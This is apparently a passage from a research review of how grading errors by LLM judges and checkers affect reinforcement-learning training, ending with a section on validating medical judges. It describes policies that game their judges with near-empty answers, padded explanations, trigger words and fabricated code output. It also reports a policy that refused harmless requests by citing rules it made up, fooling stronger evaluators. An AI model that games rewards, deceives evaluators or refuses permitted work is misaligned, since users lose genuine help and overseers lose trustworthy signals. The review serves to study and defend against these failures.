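The fourth row is the closest to a yes-or-no judge that errs independently on each answer. In that row, a 10% error rate lowered Qwen3 8B's score by 2.1 points and GLM4 9B's by 4.9, so the finding that losses are small at error rates up to 20% shouldn't be applied to such a judge. Many of these scores come from only one or two runs. Real judges also make correlated errors within a group, but those errors are likely to recur whenever the question comes up, which Plesner and colleagues did not simulate.

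Plesner and colleagues added no errors to one part of the reward, the −0.25 penalty for a response without a block of code. Before training, Qwen3 8B scored 0.487, and many early responses ran out of tokens before finishing. Some of the rise to 0.890 must have come from learning to finish and present a program, which the policy could learn from the penalty however inaccurate the test results were. The researchers can't separate this gain from the gain in solving problems, so the experiment probably overstates how well a policy learns to solve problems from noisy rewards. At an error rate of 50%, where J is zero, the best scores still averaged 0.599, but the final scores averaged 0.355 and varied widely between runs.

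Plesner and colleagues also tried 25 combinations of false positive and false negative rates, but their design can't show which kind of error is worse. They decided once per group whether to turn all passes into failures, and separately whether to turn all failures into passes. If exactly one of these happens, every program in the group gets the same reward and the model learns nothing from that group. Swapping the two rates therefore doesn't change the advantages. Rad and colleagues' pair of settings is more direct evidence that false positives do more harm.

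### Two real judges

In another experiment, Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a judge that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. The policy's best score was 0.900 with exact unit tests, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge, and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge from the same family.

Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct programs, so false negatives can't explain the difference. The 4B judge had lower precision, but precision also falls when a policy writes fewer correct programs, and the judges were grading different policies. Each judge had only one run.

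The 4B run reached its best score early and then declined to 0.652, well below the 0.812 that policies trained with 40% of groups flipped reached at the same step. Meanwhile, the judge's rewards kept rising. A policy that has learned to trigger the judge's mistakes would produce this combination, but random errors with J above zero shouldn't.

### Models differ widely

Lv, Xie and colleagues found even more tolerance of grading errors in mathematics (*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, 2025). For a chosen share of the questions, they flipped the reward for every answer. Gupta and Joshi report that in this experiment, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 with rewards flipped for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. With rewards flipped for 50% of questions, the model didn't learn.

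J averaged only 0.2, so a loss of about four points is surprisingly small. This may be partly because the starting score was only 4.8%. A model of this size can solve far more of these problems than that, so much of the rise probably came from presenting answers properly, which may need only a weak signal.

In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the grades for 30% of questions were flipped, although J was 0.4, which should only have slowed its learning. The model may simply be hard to train this way. In Plesner and colleagues' coding experiment, its score fell from a best of 0.658 to 0.505 by the end of training, even with exact tests.

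It would be wrong to conclude that Qwen models tolerate errors and Llama models don't. El Mansouri and colleagues flipped the reward of each answer independently and found the opposite on MATH, a larger collection of competition problems:

| Model | No errors | FPR 10%, FNR 20% | FPR 30%, FNR 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 52.2% | 39.5% | 24.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.9% | 39.7% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.8% | 51.0% | 52.6% |

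With J at 0.7, Qwen3-4B lost nearly 13 points, while Plesner and colleagues' group flips would have caused a loss of about half a point. Gupta and Joshi attribute part of the loss to the training setup. El Mansouri and colleagues used a fixed amount of training, a penalty for drift, and no cap on how far one update could move the policy. In a short test, restoring the cap raised accuracy under noise by about six points. A developer can't take a tolerable error rate from one of these studies and apply it to another model or setup.

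### Correcting for known error rates

If random errors shrink the signal by a known factor, a developer can try to restore it. Cai and colleagues propose two corrections, which they call backward and forward. The backward correction replaces each reward with

corrected reward = (reward − FPR) / J

For their judge, an accepted answer would get 1.32 instead of 1, and a rejected one would get −0.67 instead of 0. Correct answers would then average exactly 1 and wrong answers 0, as they would with a perfect judge. The correction doesn't make individual verdicts more accurate, and dividing by J makes the rewards noisier, which becomes a problem when J is small.

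GRPO's normalization removes any added constant and any change of scale, so it would cancel this correction if applied afterward. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore use the correction with Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, or they divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that error-free rewards would have had.

For Dr. GRPO, the FPR still cancels, so the correction amounts to dividing every advantage by J. With J at 0.5, that doubles every update from the reward. Common optimizers largely offset such a constant factor, so with them the main effect is to weaken the penalty for drift. A developer could do the same by lowering the penalty, without measuring any error rates. The weaker penalty would also explain why, with an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 20%, the correction raised Llama-3.2-1B from 59.8% to 71.0% on GSM8K, well above the 65.7% it reached without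 errors. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularization, but a simpler explanation is that the original settings held the policy back.

With real reward models as graders, El Mansouri and colleagues' correction added 2.3 to 6.7 points on GSM8K and 0.1 to 1.5 points on code. Most of these gains could be due to chance, because two methods that should be equivalent differed by 3.7 points in one of their comparisons. Qwen3-0.6B scored 76.5% without the correction and 72.8% when the correction was followed by the ordinary GRPO normalization, which by their own argument gives the same advantages as no correction.

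The forward correction needs only the FNR. It gives accepted answers a weight of FNR and rejected ones a weight of FNR − 1, so that correct answers average zero and wrong ones average below zero. With Cai and colleagues' judge, the weights are +0.162 and −0.838, and wrong answers average −0.50, which is −J. The update points the same way as with a perfect judge, and it is more stable under heavier noise because it doesn't require dividing by J.

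Cai and colleagues estimate the false negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck some of the answers that a rule-based checker has rejected, about 10% of them according to Gupta and Joshi. When the researchers made the checker reject correct answers in certain formats, the forward correction raised the average score from 20.4 to 31.2. With a real checker's errors, the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points.

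### When errors depend on the question

Both corrections rely on average error rates, so they can't repair errors concentrated on particular questions. On a question with a mistaken reference, J may be negative, and multiplying the update by a positive number then makes the policy learn the mistake faster.

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Zhu and Kang (2026) replaced reference answers with wrong answers that the model itself had given. Accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were wrong. The forward correction failed even with the true error rates, and only rechecking the references helped.

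These losses are larger than some earlier work suggested. Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR* (2026) disputes a claim that training on entirely incorrect answers lowers performance by only 5%. The findings probably differ in part because sets of "incorrect" answers can contain correct ones, as Zhu and Kang found when they built theirs.

The mistaken reference is the more realistic case for medicine. If an exam key is out of date, or a judge doesn't know that two disease names are synonyms, the same error will recur every time the question comes up, so its effect won't average out.

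### Gains from random rewards

Another difficulty with this evidence is that some models improve when the reward contains no information. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao's team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. J was zero, so the policy should have drifted without improving. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen model's gains mostly disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

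Researchers still disagree about the cause. Shao's team attributes it to the cap on updates. Random pushes up and down should cancel on average, but Plesner and colleagues show that they stop cancelling once a token's probability moves beyond the cap's limits. According to Shao's team, the resulting bias strengthens the model's existing habits, including its useful habit of reasoning in the style of computer code.

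Another group suspects that the model had seen the test problems during training. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that the model couldn't have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. A third group argues that the bias from the cap is too small to matter and that strong models from other families can also gain from random rewards.

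Whichever explanation is right, a small loss under noisy rewards is weak evidence that a model tolerates noise if it would have gained nearly as much from random rewards. This concern applies most to Qwen models on older mathematics benchmarks, and 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy use a Qwen model. It also applies to Lv and colleagues' result, because Qwen2.5-7B still exceeded 70% when they rewarded it only for using phrases typical of careful reasoning, without checking its answers. But the same model learned nothing when they flipped the rewards for half of the questions, so correct rewards did make some difference.

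Gupta and Joshi recommend that every study include a run with random rewards for comparison. Rad and colleagues' experiment includes one, the setting where J is zero. The policy gained 0.6 points in that run and 8.0 with a perfect grader. Because nearly all of the improvement depended on correct grading, the experiment is better evidence about grading errors than a MATH-500 score from a Qwen model.

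## How training exploits a judge's consistent errors

If a judge usually accepts a certain kind of worthless answer, each reward for such an answer makes the policy more likely to write another. The policy can't exploit random errors this way, because nothing it writes makes them more likely.

Suppose a policy solves a hard question about one time in eight. A group of eight responses might contain one correct answer, six wrong ones, and one response that stops after a stock opening phrase without giving an answer. If the judge accepts the near-empty response as well as the correct one, both get the same positive advantage.

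The update probably reinforces the near-empty answer more than a correct solution, because the near-empty answer uses the same few words for every question. Rewarding it on one question makes it more likely on all of them, while rewarding a correct solution helps only partly with the next question, which needs a different solution. If the judge accepts the near-empty answer two times in three, it receives a reward about five times as often as a genuine attempt. The average reward then rises while the share of correct answers falls.

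*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses this loop for a grader that has fixed flaws and never rejects a correct answer. It tracks the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Part of the pressure on this share is proportional to its size, so accepted errors help produce more of them. The rest depends on what the policy learns from its correct answers. If learning to favour correct answers over rejected ones also leads the policy to favour them over accepted errors, this learning holds the share down and can even make it fall. A policy therefore won't necessarily exploit a flaw in its judge.

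### A policy that stopped answering

Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each answer with a reference. During training, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the policy moved far from its starting point despite a penalty for drift. The researchers then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. In 94% of cases, it wrote one opening phrase and stopped. Most of its other outputs were similar openings. The judge marked about 90% of all the outputs correct.

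Language models often begin a solution with a phrase like this, so the policy probably arrived at this answer by stopping there a few times by chance.

Zhao and colleagues then tested a dozen judges with ten near-empty answers, each either punctuation or a stock opening, to questions from five test sets. The table shows the results alongside the judges' agreement with human graders on ordinary answers.

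| Judge | Kappa with human graders | Near-empty answers accepted, average | Highest rate for one answer on one test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues' 7B judge | 0.91 | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.73 | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| *General-Reasoner*'s 1.5B judge | 0.70 | 9.7% | 87.0% |

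A strict verdict format didn't prevent these errors. The general-purpose judges' prompt required a one-word verdict and included a rule for unclear answers, both much like those in Su and colleagues' prompt.

A judge can agree with human graders at a kappa of 0.88 and still accept two thirds of near-empty answers, because the graders saw ordinary answers from a working model, which almost never writes near-empty ones. In a sample of 174,760 answers from another small model, researchers found only 19 worthless answers of the known kinds. At that rate, a test set of 500 answers has about a 5% chance of containing at least one. Such a test therefore can't measure how a judge handles the unusual answers that a policy might learn to write.

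The top row of the table is surprising, because Su and colleagues trained their 7B judge to copy the 72B model's verdicts. It copied them well on ordinary answers but picked up little of that model's tendency to accept near-empty ones. Zhao and colleagues don't explain why, but the training answers may have included many unfinished last lines that the 72B model correctly rejected.

### Larger judges and newer judges

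In the Qwen2.5 family, larger judges were not always better at rejecting near-empty answers. The 0.5B model accepted the fewest, but its verdicts on ordinary answers hardly agreed with anyone else's. The 7B and 14B models did fairly well on both measures, and acceptance of near-empty answers rose again at 32B and 72B.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large judge tends to solve the question itself and then compare the reference with its own solution instead of with the policy's answer. They tested this by removing the question from the prompt. The 72B judge's acceptance rate fell from 88% to zero on school mathematics and from 79% to 3% on competition mathematics, which fits the explanation. It fell only from 62% to 50% on a set of general reasoning questions, so there must be another cause there. Medical questions are more like that set, and a medical judge often needs the question to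 decide whether two diagnoses match.

Letting the judge reason first was not a reliable defence either. With written reasoning and a majority vote over five verdicts, the 72B judge's average acceptance rate fell from 67% to 51%, but the 7B judge's rose from 13% to 40%.

All of these are older models, mostly from 2024. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested two judges released in 2026 on 471 mathematics problems, using one example of each of 14 known kinds of worthless answer. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted one near-empty answer on 85% of the problems and almost never accepted the others. Qwen3.8-27B accepted none of the 14 on more than 1.5% of the problems. The newest judge therefore seems to have lost this weakness, at least for the examples tested. The Qwen3.6 result shows why an average over many kinds of answer can mislead, since a policy may need only one reliable flaw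 to exploit a judge.

### Which flaw the policy finds first

A policy trained with a flawed judge may not learn to exploit the flaw. Su and colleagues trained policies with the same 72B judge that Zhao and colleagues used, but those policies apparently never discovered that it often accepts near-empty answers. They scored between 27% and 31% on the multi-subject test with that judge as evaluator, while near-empty answers to the same questions would have scored 51% on average under a similar prompt.

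Lyu and colleagues propose that a policy can only learn from a flaw that it triggers often enough. They call the relevant quantity *exposure*:

exposure = answers per step × share of answers that show the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

Before each run, Lyu and colleagues measured the expected number of rewards per step at the start of training for each of 14 kinds of worthless answer, including near-empty text and unsupported claims of correctness. They then trained the policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with GRPO for 300 steps. The policy wrote 256 answers per step, and a judge was the only source of reward.

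Lyu and colleagues used as the policy the model that had written only 19 such answers in 174,760. That was far too few for the experiment, so they seeded the patterns by fine-tuning the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with worthless ones. Each kind of worthless answer made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the set. They made three versions with the shares rotated, so they could vary how often the policy wrote a pattern while the judge's acceptance rate stayed the same.

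In one later run, fine-tuning had left the policy with two kinds of unsupported claim. The first appeared in 2.1% of its answers and the judge accepted it 61% of the time, for an exposure of 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61, or 3.3 rewards per step. The second appeared in only 0.6% of answers and the judge accepted it 90% of the time, for an exposure of about 1.4. The policy exploited the more common claim first, even though the judge accepted the rarer one more often. The rise was clear by step 60, and Lyu and colleagues had predicted step 82, with a range from 44 to 153.

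Of the 36 main runs, with seven judges, 12 ended in exploitation. Lyu and colleagues ran six more with only two seeded patterns each, chosen so that exposure disagreed with one of its two factors. The table shows how often each measure named the pattern that the policy exploited first:

| Measure before training | Main runs with exploitation (12) | Runs with two seeded patterns (6) |
|---|---|---|
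| Exposure | 12 | 6 |
| Judge's acceptance rate alone | 6 | 2 |
| Policy's frequency alone | 2 | 4 |

Exposure has a smaller advantage over the acceptance rate in predicting whether a policy will exploit a pattern at all. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, exposure ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 97.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the acceptance rate alone. A developer who knows only the judge's acceptance rates can therefore make a fairly good list of dangerous patterns, but can't reliably predict which one the policy will exploit first.

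Exposure also predicts only which pattern the policy exploits first. In three of the six runs with two patterns, the policy later switched to the other one. Once nearly every answer in a group makes a claim that the judge accepts 61% of the time, making that claim no longer earns more than the group's average reward. A claim that the judge accepts 90% of the time still does, as long as the policy still sometimes makes it. Blocking the first exploit may therefore only change which one the policy learns. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the winning pattern in two runs, the policy exploited another one 10 or 20 steps later than it had exploited the original.

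### Why hard questions are dangerous

Lyu and colleagues trained separate policies on hard questions, which the original model answered correctly 17% of the time, and on easy ones, which it got right 76% of the time. In 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the questions, seven policies trained on the hard set exploited the judge, while none trained on the easy set did, even though some patterns in the easy set had exposures as high as 9.4.

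The judges accepted worthless answers equally often on hard and easy questions. The difference came from how often they accepted the other answers in the group. On hard questions, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all answers early in training, so an accepted answer was unusual and got an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy questions, they accepted nearly two thirds, and the advantage was only 0.7 to 0.8. An accepted exploit therefore got an advantage about 2.6 times as large on a hard question.

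A worthless answer must also do better than the group average. If *q* is the share of answers that the judge accepts, the average advantage of a pattern is

average advantage = (acceptance rate of the pattern − *q*) / √(*q* × (1 − *q*))

For a pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time, this is +0.98 when *q* is 0.21 and −0.06 when *q* is 0.64. Training would therefore strongly encourage the pattern on hard questions and slightly discourage it on easy ones, where a genuine attempt is more likely to earn a reward. The same formula explains the one failed prediction in four runs where Lyu and colleagues blocked a pattern. The pattern they expected to win had an acceptance rate of 30%, barely above the group's 26%.

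The hard and easy questions came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not fully explain the contrast. But developers often remove easy questions, as Chen and colleagues did, and these may be the questions on which exploitation is least likely.

### How far the prediction carries

Lyu and colleagues studied only one policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter model answering mathematics questions with whole-number answers. The 12 main runs with exploitation began from only three fine-tuned starting points, and worthless answers made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. The six runs with two patterns are more realistic because the patterns' combined share was 3% to 3.8%, but they cover just two judges. A larger policy might also find patterns that nobody has listed.

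Unseeded policies can also learn to exploit such flaws, as the policy in Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run did. Gupta and Joshi report another experiment in which five of ten runs collapsed on competition mathematics, mostly into empty outputs that became dominant within about 170 steps. However, Lyu and colleagues' unseeded policy never exploited its judge in 300 steps.

Exploitation might have appeared in a longer run. In the main runs, the number of steps before exploitation was roughly inversely proportional to the exposure. Without seeding, the exposure would have been at most 0.03. If the trend held that far outside the data, exploitation would begin after about 10,000 steps, which is close to the length of DeepSeek's R1-Zero run. This estimate is rough, since training could also eliminate a rare pattern before it earns enough rewards. Still, it suggests that finding no exploitation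 in a few hundred steps is weak evidence that a run of many thousands would avoid it.

### Delay, plateau or collapse

Finding a flaw in the judge doesn't always ruin a policy. Egashira and colleagues built faults into an exact checker for sums of long decimal numbers, so they always knew the true score. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, starting from about 20% correct. Gupta and Joshi report that training with the unaltered checker led to a final score of 85.6%.

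| Fault in the checker | Result |
|---|---|
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final score |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right one | Plateau below the score with an exact checker |
| Accepts any answer that contains "Certainly" | Plateau at 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer that contains "python" | Collapse to 0.6% |

By about step 50, the checker that accepted close answers was passing nearly every wrong answer, so the policy could gain little reward by becoming more exact.

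The two trigger words had such different effects because the policy learned a way of answering along with each word. It put "Certainly" at the start of its answer and then usually did the sum correctly. With "python", it wrote what looked like computer code and made up the output. The code earned a reward without any correct arithmetic, so the policy lost its original ability to do the sums.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that answers containing a trigger would get from an exact checker. It is positive if those answers are correct more often than the policy's other answers. In further runs, they used many three-word phrases as triggers. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau whether they were common or rare, and the rare ones spread along with the correct answers. Among phrases with a negative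 value, common ones led to collapse and rare ones mostly died out.

Near-empty answers can take over, as they did in Zhao and colleagues' policy, even though they are rare at first and always wrong and so should die out by that pattern. One possible reason is that a near-empty answer contains little except the trigger, so almost the whole update strengthens the trigger, whereas a three-word phrase is a small part of a long answer, most of which has nothing to do with the reward.

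The checker's initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of the checker that accepted close answers, keeping only the values on one side of the correct answer. The new checker accepted fewer wrong answers, but the policies did worse, especially OLMo3-7B. A plausible explanation is that near misses on both sides still centre on the right answer, while a one-sided range teaches the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

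Consistent false negatives did far less harm, even in an extreme case. The checker rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first meant nearly all correct answers. Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3 learned to write answers that the language detector misclassified. Both then improved at arithmetic after a delay. A policy can escape a false negative by changing how it presents a correct answer. But if a judge rejects every correct answer in a subject, for instance because it doesn't recognize the terminology, changing the presentation doesn't help and the policy can't learn that subject.

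Some consistent false positives also stay harmless. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which incomplete tests for code raised the training reward by 8.4 points without affecting accuracy on other problems. The number of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps, presumably because no single trick let the policy pass many different tests with incorrect code.

### Padding instead of empty answers

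Exploits can also look like thorough work. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. They could calculate exactly which facts determined each decision, so they knew the true quality of every explanation.

One of the faulty graders checked whether the cited facts were enough to determine the decision but did not penalize irrelevant ones. The policy learned to cite more facts, in one case eight when only three mattered. By the end of training, the faulty grader scored the policy's explanations 0.94 out of 1, while their true quality had fallen from 0.73 to 0.67. Training with the exact grader raised true quality to 0.87. The length of the explanations didn't reveal the padding, because the policy cited more facts without writing unusually many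 words.

The medical counterpart is an answer that lists several diagnoses. It would look much more respectable than an empty answer, and a person who read a few examples might mistake it for caution.

Arunkumar and colleagues also found that one faulty grader, a language model judge, did no damage. Its scores differed from the exact ones but mostly ranked explanations in the same order, and the policy trained with it did about as well as the one trained with the exact grader. The judge only had to identify which facts an explanation cited, which is a narrow task, but the result shows that a judge can be inaccurate without being exploitable, at least in a run of 150 steps.

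### More accurate judges, worse runs

*From Accuracy to Robustness* reports a case in which fine-tuning a judge to make it more accurate made training more vulnerable to exploitation. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with a rule-based checker, and in some runs a judge rechecked the answers that the rule rejected.

With the rule alone, the best average score on six benchmarks was 55.0%. Adding a general-purpose 1.5B judge raised it to 57.3%. The researchers then fine-tuned that judge on examples of correct grading, which improved its precision and recall, but the best score with the new judge was only 55.6%. After about 450 steps, the reward from the fine-tuned judge rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy fell, and training eventually collapsed. The policy had learned to write single characters or long stretches of gibberish. The 55.6% comes from the best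 point of the run, so the final policy would have scored lower.

The researchers also gave a range of judges worthless answers of various kinds. The table compares four of them, with accuracy measured on answers that the rule-based checker had not accepted:

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Worthless answers accepted, by kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose 1.5B | 0.68 | 0.49 | 5% to 26% |
| The same judge after fine-tuning | 0.73 | 0.62 | 11% to 35% |
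| *General-Reasoner*'s 1.5B judge | 0.90 | 0.86 | 4% to 29% |
| xVerify-3B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0% to 1% |

The last two judges have the same precision, but one accepts up to 29% of certain worthless answers and the other accepts almost none. The first is the small judge Aggarwal and colleagues used when their policy ended up worse than before training, and this weakness may be part of the reason. The other, xVerify-3B, gives its verdict without writing any reasoning that a misleading answer could steer. In a training run, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment.

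It is harder to explain why no policy in that study exploited the general-purpose judge, which also accepted many worthless answers. The researchers suggest that their policy was too weak to find the flaws. Lyu and colleagues tested the same two judges with identical starting policies, so differences between those policies cannot explain their results. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary answers, at 97.9% compared with 93.3%, but on hard questions policies exploited it in all three runs and the general-purpose judge in only one. The fine-tuned judge had higher exposures, accepting two kinds of near-empty answer 63% and 61% of the time, compared with 13% and 37% for the general-purpose judge.

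Accuracy measures a judge's errors on the answers a policy writes now, but exploitation depends on errors that are too rare in those answers to affect the accuracy score. Across Lyu and colleagues' four main judges, accuracy predicted exploitation worse than chance. Four judges are too few to show that accuracy is harmful, but the result doesn't support using accuracy as a measure of safety.

### Policies that fool the evaluator too

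In several of these studies, researchers noticed the problem because a second, stronger judge disagreed with the one used in training. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this safeguard can fail. The judges in this study scored answers to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9, without a reference answer. The standard of quality was a large model, GPT-OSS-120B, which labelled the examples used to train smaller judges and later evaluated the policies trained with those judges.

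Policies trained with judges that gave a score immediately eventually got near-perfect scores from those judges but falling scores from GPT-OSS-120B. This familiar failure occurred with judges of all sizes from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, though the decline came later with larger judges.

Judges that reasoned before scoring only seemed to solve the problem. Policies trained with them got rising scores from GPT-OSS-120B as well, improving rapidly after 700 to 1,000 steps. But when Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 answers from one such policy, based on Llama-3.1-8B, they found that it had stopped helping users. In every answer, it refused a harmless request by appealing to rules it had made up, then praised its own refusal. The researchers changed the evaluator's instructions several times to target this pattern, but GPT-OSS-120B still gave high scores.

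The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. GPT-4.1 compares answers in the public benchmark Arena-Hard, and on the creative writing portion the policy beat the baseline model about 90% of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5. Policies based on two other models did not do as well there, so the result depends partly on the starting model.

Liu and colleagues had trained the reasoning judges to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's chains of reasoning. This seems to have mattered, because judges that learned to reason without those examples produced policies that fooled only the training judge. The small judges may have inherited the large one's weaknesses along with its way of reasoning. If so, a policy that learned to fool a small judge would also have learned to fool the large one. The same could have happened in Su and colleagues' experiments, where the evaluator was also the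 small judge's teacher.

A judge's agreement with the standard, GPT-OSS-120B, again failed to predict whether the policies it trained would fool other judges. A 14B judge without reasoning, given lists of criteria, scored 89.7 out of 100 for agreement, but its policies fooled only the training judge. A 4B reasoning judge scored lower, at 85.9, and produced the policy that fooled every judge.

A judge with a reference answer would probably reject most of these refusals, because they don't contain the answer. But Zhao and colleagues' judges also had reference answers, and many still accepted answers with no content. A second judge therefore helps detect exploitation only if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses, which is hard to establish without a check that doesn't rely on a language model.

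### What the training record can't reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that training records, such as rewards, answers and changes in the policy, are not enough on their own to detect exploitation. Two cases can have the same policy, questions and verdicts, even though every accepted answer is correct in one case and some are wrong in the other. Training uses only the verdicts, so it runs identically in both cases and leaves the same record. No program given only this record can tell the cases apart, however much data it has.

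The proof applies to a monitor with no knowledge of correctness beyond the judge's verdicts. A person who reads an output with no answer in it has such knowledge, because they can see that the output is wrong. Zhao and colleagues' run also showed an obvious warning sign, since the responses became very short. But short responses don't prove exploitation, because a policy that learns to answer concisely also produces them. Exploitation doesn't always shorten responses either, since the padded explanations in Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment were of ordinary length. Finding out how many accepted answers are wrong requires checking a sample of them by a method that doesn't depend on the judge.

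## Agreement between judges and clinicians

In medicine, researchers usually check a judge by having a clinician decide which answers in a sample are correct, then counting how often the judge agrees. The count is informative only if the clinician and the judge apply the same grading rule, and medical answers can usually be graded by more than one.

### What makes a medical answer hard to grade

Suppose a question describes a slow-healing skin ulcer, and the reference answer is "cutaneous leishmaniasis", a parasitic infection spread by sandflies. A strict judge accepts only the same diagnosis at the same level of detail, while a lenient judge accepts any answer compatible with the reference.

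| Policy's answer | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Oriental sore | Correct | Correct |
| Leishmaniasis | Incorrect | Correct |
| Cutaneous leishmaniasis due to *Leishmania major* | Incorrect | Correct |
| Cutaneous leishmaniasis or sporotrichosis | Incorrect | Correct |
| Cutaneous leishmaniasis, which garlic will cure | Correct | Correct |

"Oriental sore" is an old name for the disease, so both judges should accept it if they know the term. *Med-R³* (Lu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used DeepSeek-V3 as a judge to handle synonyms and paraphrases when training models that search the medical literature while they reason.

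The second answer is true but too general. Leishmaniasis also has a visceral form, which affects internal organs and can be fatal, so the missing word matters to the patient. The third answer is more specific than the reference. Treatment depends partly on the species of parasite, but if nothing in the question identifies the species, the species given is a guess. Clinicians could reasonably accept or reject either answer, depending on what they think the question was meant to test.

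Judges seem to find specificity difficult too. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies and compared agreement rates between judges and experts from 13 of them. The lowest, 66%, came from a task in which GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a medical term was correct, too broad, too narrow or unrelated. (Four labels also leave more room for disagreement than two.)

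The fourth answer hedges between two diseases. Only one diagnosis is right here, although other questions have several acceptable answers, such as two equally good treatments. Lu and colleagues compromise by giving 2 points for a fully correct answer, 1 for a partly correct one, such as a list that includes the right diagnosis, and 0 for a wrong one. Under this rule, a policy never raises its average score by listing the two most likely diagnoses instead of only the most likely one, but a longer list can raise it. If three diagnoses have probabilities of 40%, 30% and 20%, naming only the first scores 0.8 points on average, while listing all three scores 0.9.

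The last answer gives the right diagnosis, but its advice could leave the patient untreated. A judge that compares only diagnoses accepts it even under the stricter rule. A rubric can also cover the advice. In *HuatuoGPT-3*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Chat write rubrics of up to eight criteria for 10,000 open medical tasks, and gave it a sample rubric on the same disease. Under that sample rubric, an answer loses nine points if it fails to warn that home remedies such as garlic don't cure the infection.

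The same sample rubric also deducts eight points from an answer for saying that confirming the diagnosis is crucial. This deduction looks like a mistake. A judge could agree with every doctor about whether an answer meets this criterion and still penalise good advice.

In one of the finished tasks, the patient has an aneurysm in the main artery of the upper arm and poor kidney function. The rubric takes off ten points for management that ignores the kidneys. A judge that compared only the diagnosis would reward a policy that correctly named the aneurysm but then ordered a scan with a contrast dye, which could harm the kidneys.

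If clinicians label the answers in the table by the strict rule, the lenient judge accepts all three wrong answers and has a false positive rate of 100%. If they label by the lenient rule, the same verdicts are all correct. When Chen and colleagues trained HuatuoGPT-o1, their prompt asked GPT-4o whether the response was correct but gave no rule for broad, narrow or multiple answers. GPT-4o therefore had to set its own standard, and whoever checked its verdicts presumably did the same.

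### How to build a validation study

Researchers first have to decide who supplies the gold labels. A doctor in the relevant specialty can best tell whether a difference in wording matters, but specialists are expensive, so studies often economise. Chen, Xie and colleagues had a doctor check the judge's verdicts and a senior medical student check the rubrics. The student, who could read the original case reports and search the web, found problems with 4 of 130 rubrics.

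The clinicians should follow the same instructions as the judge and shouldn't see its verdicts, which might sway them. At least two should label each answer separately, and a third can settle disagreements between them. With only one clinician, researchers can't tell whether the judge or the clinician is wrong when the two disagree.

The answers should come from the policy that the judge will be used to train, but a strong policy writes few wrong ones. If the policy gets 90% of its questions right, a sample of 200 answers contains about 20 wrong ones. If the judge accepts three of them, the estimated false positive rate is 15%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 38%.

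Developers also have to choose how to measure agreement. For a yes-or-no judge, they need both the false positive and false negative rates. For judges that give scores, studies often report the correlation with the doctors' scores. Correlation ignores constant differences, so a judge that scores every answer two points higher than the doctors do can still correlate perfectly with them. This isn't a problem for GRPO, because a constant added to every score in a group cancels out.

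A high correlation between judges and clinicians can also mislead when it is calculated across many questions, because it may show only that the judge can tell questions the policy answers well from those it answers badly. GRPO compares answers to the same question, so a judge used for training has to rank those answers correctly, and researchers should calculate the correlation within each question.

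### When clinicians disagree

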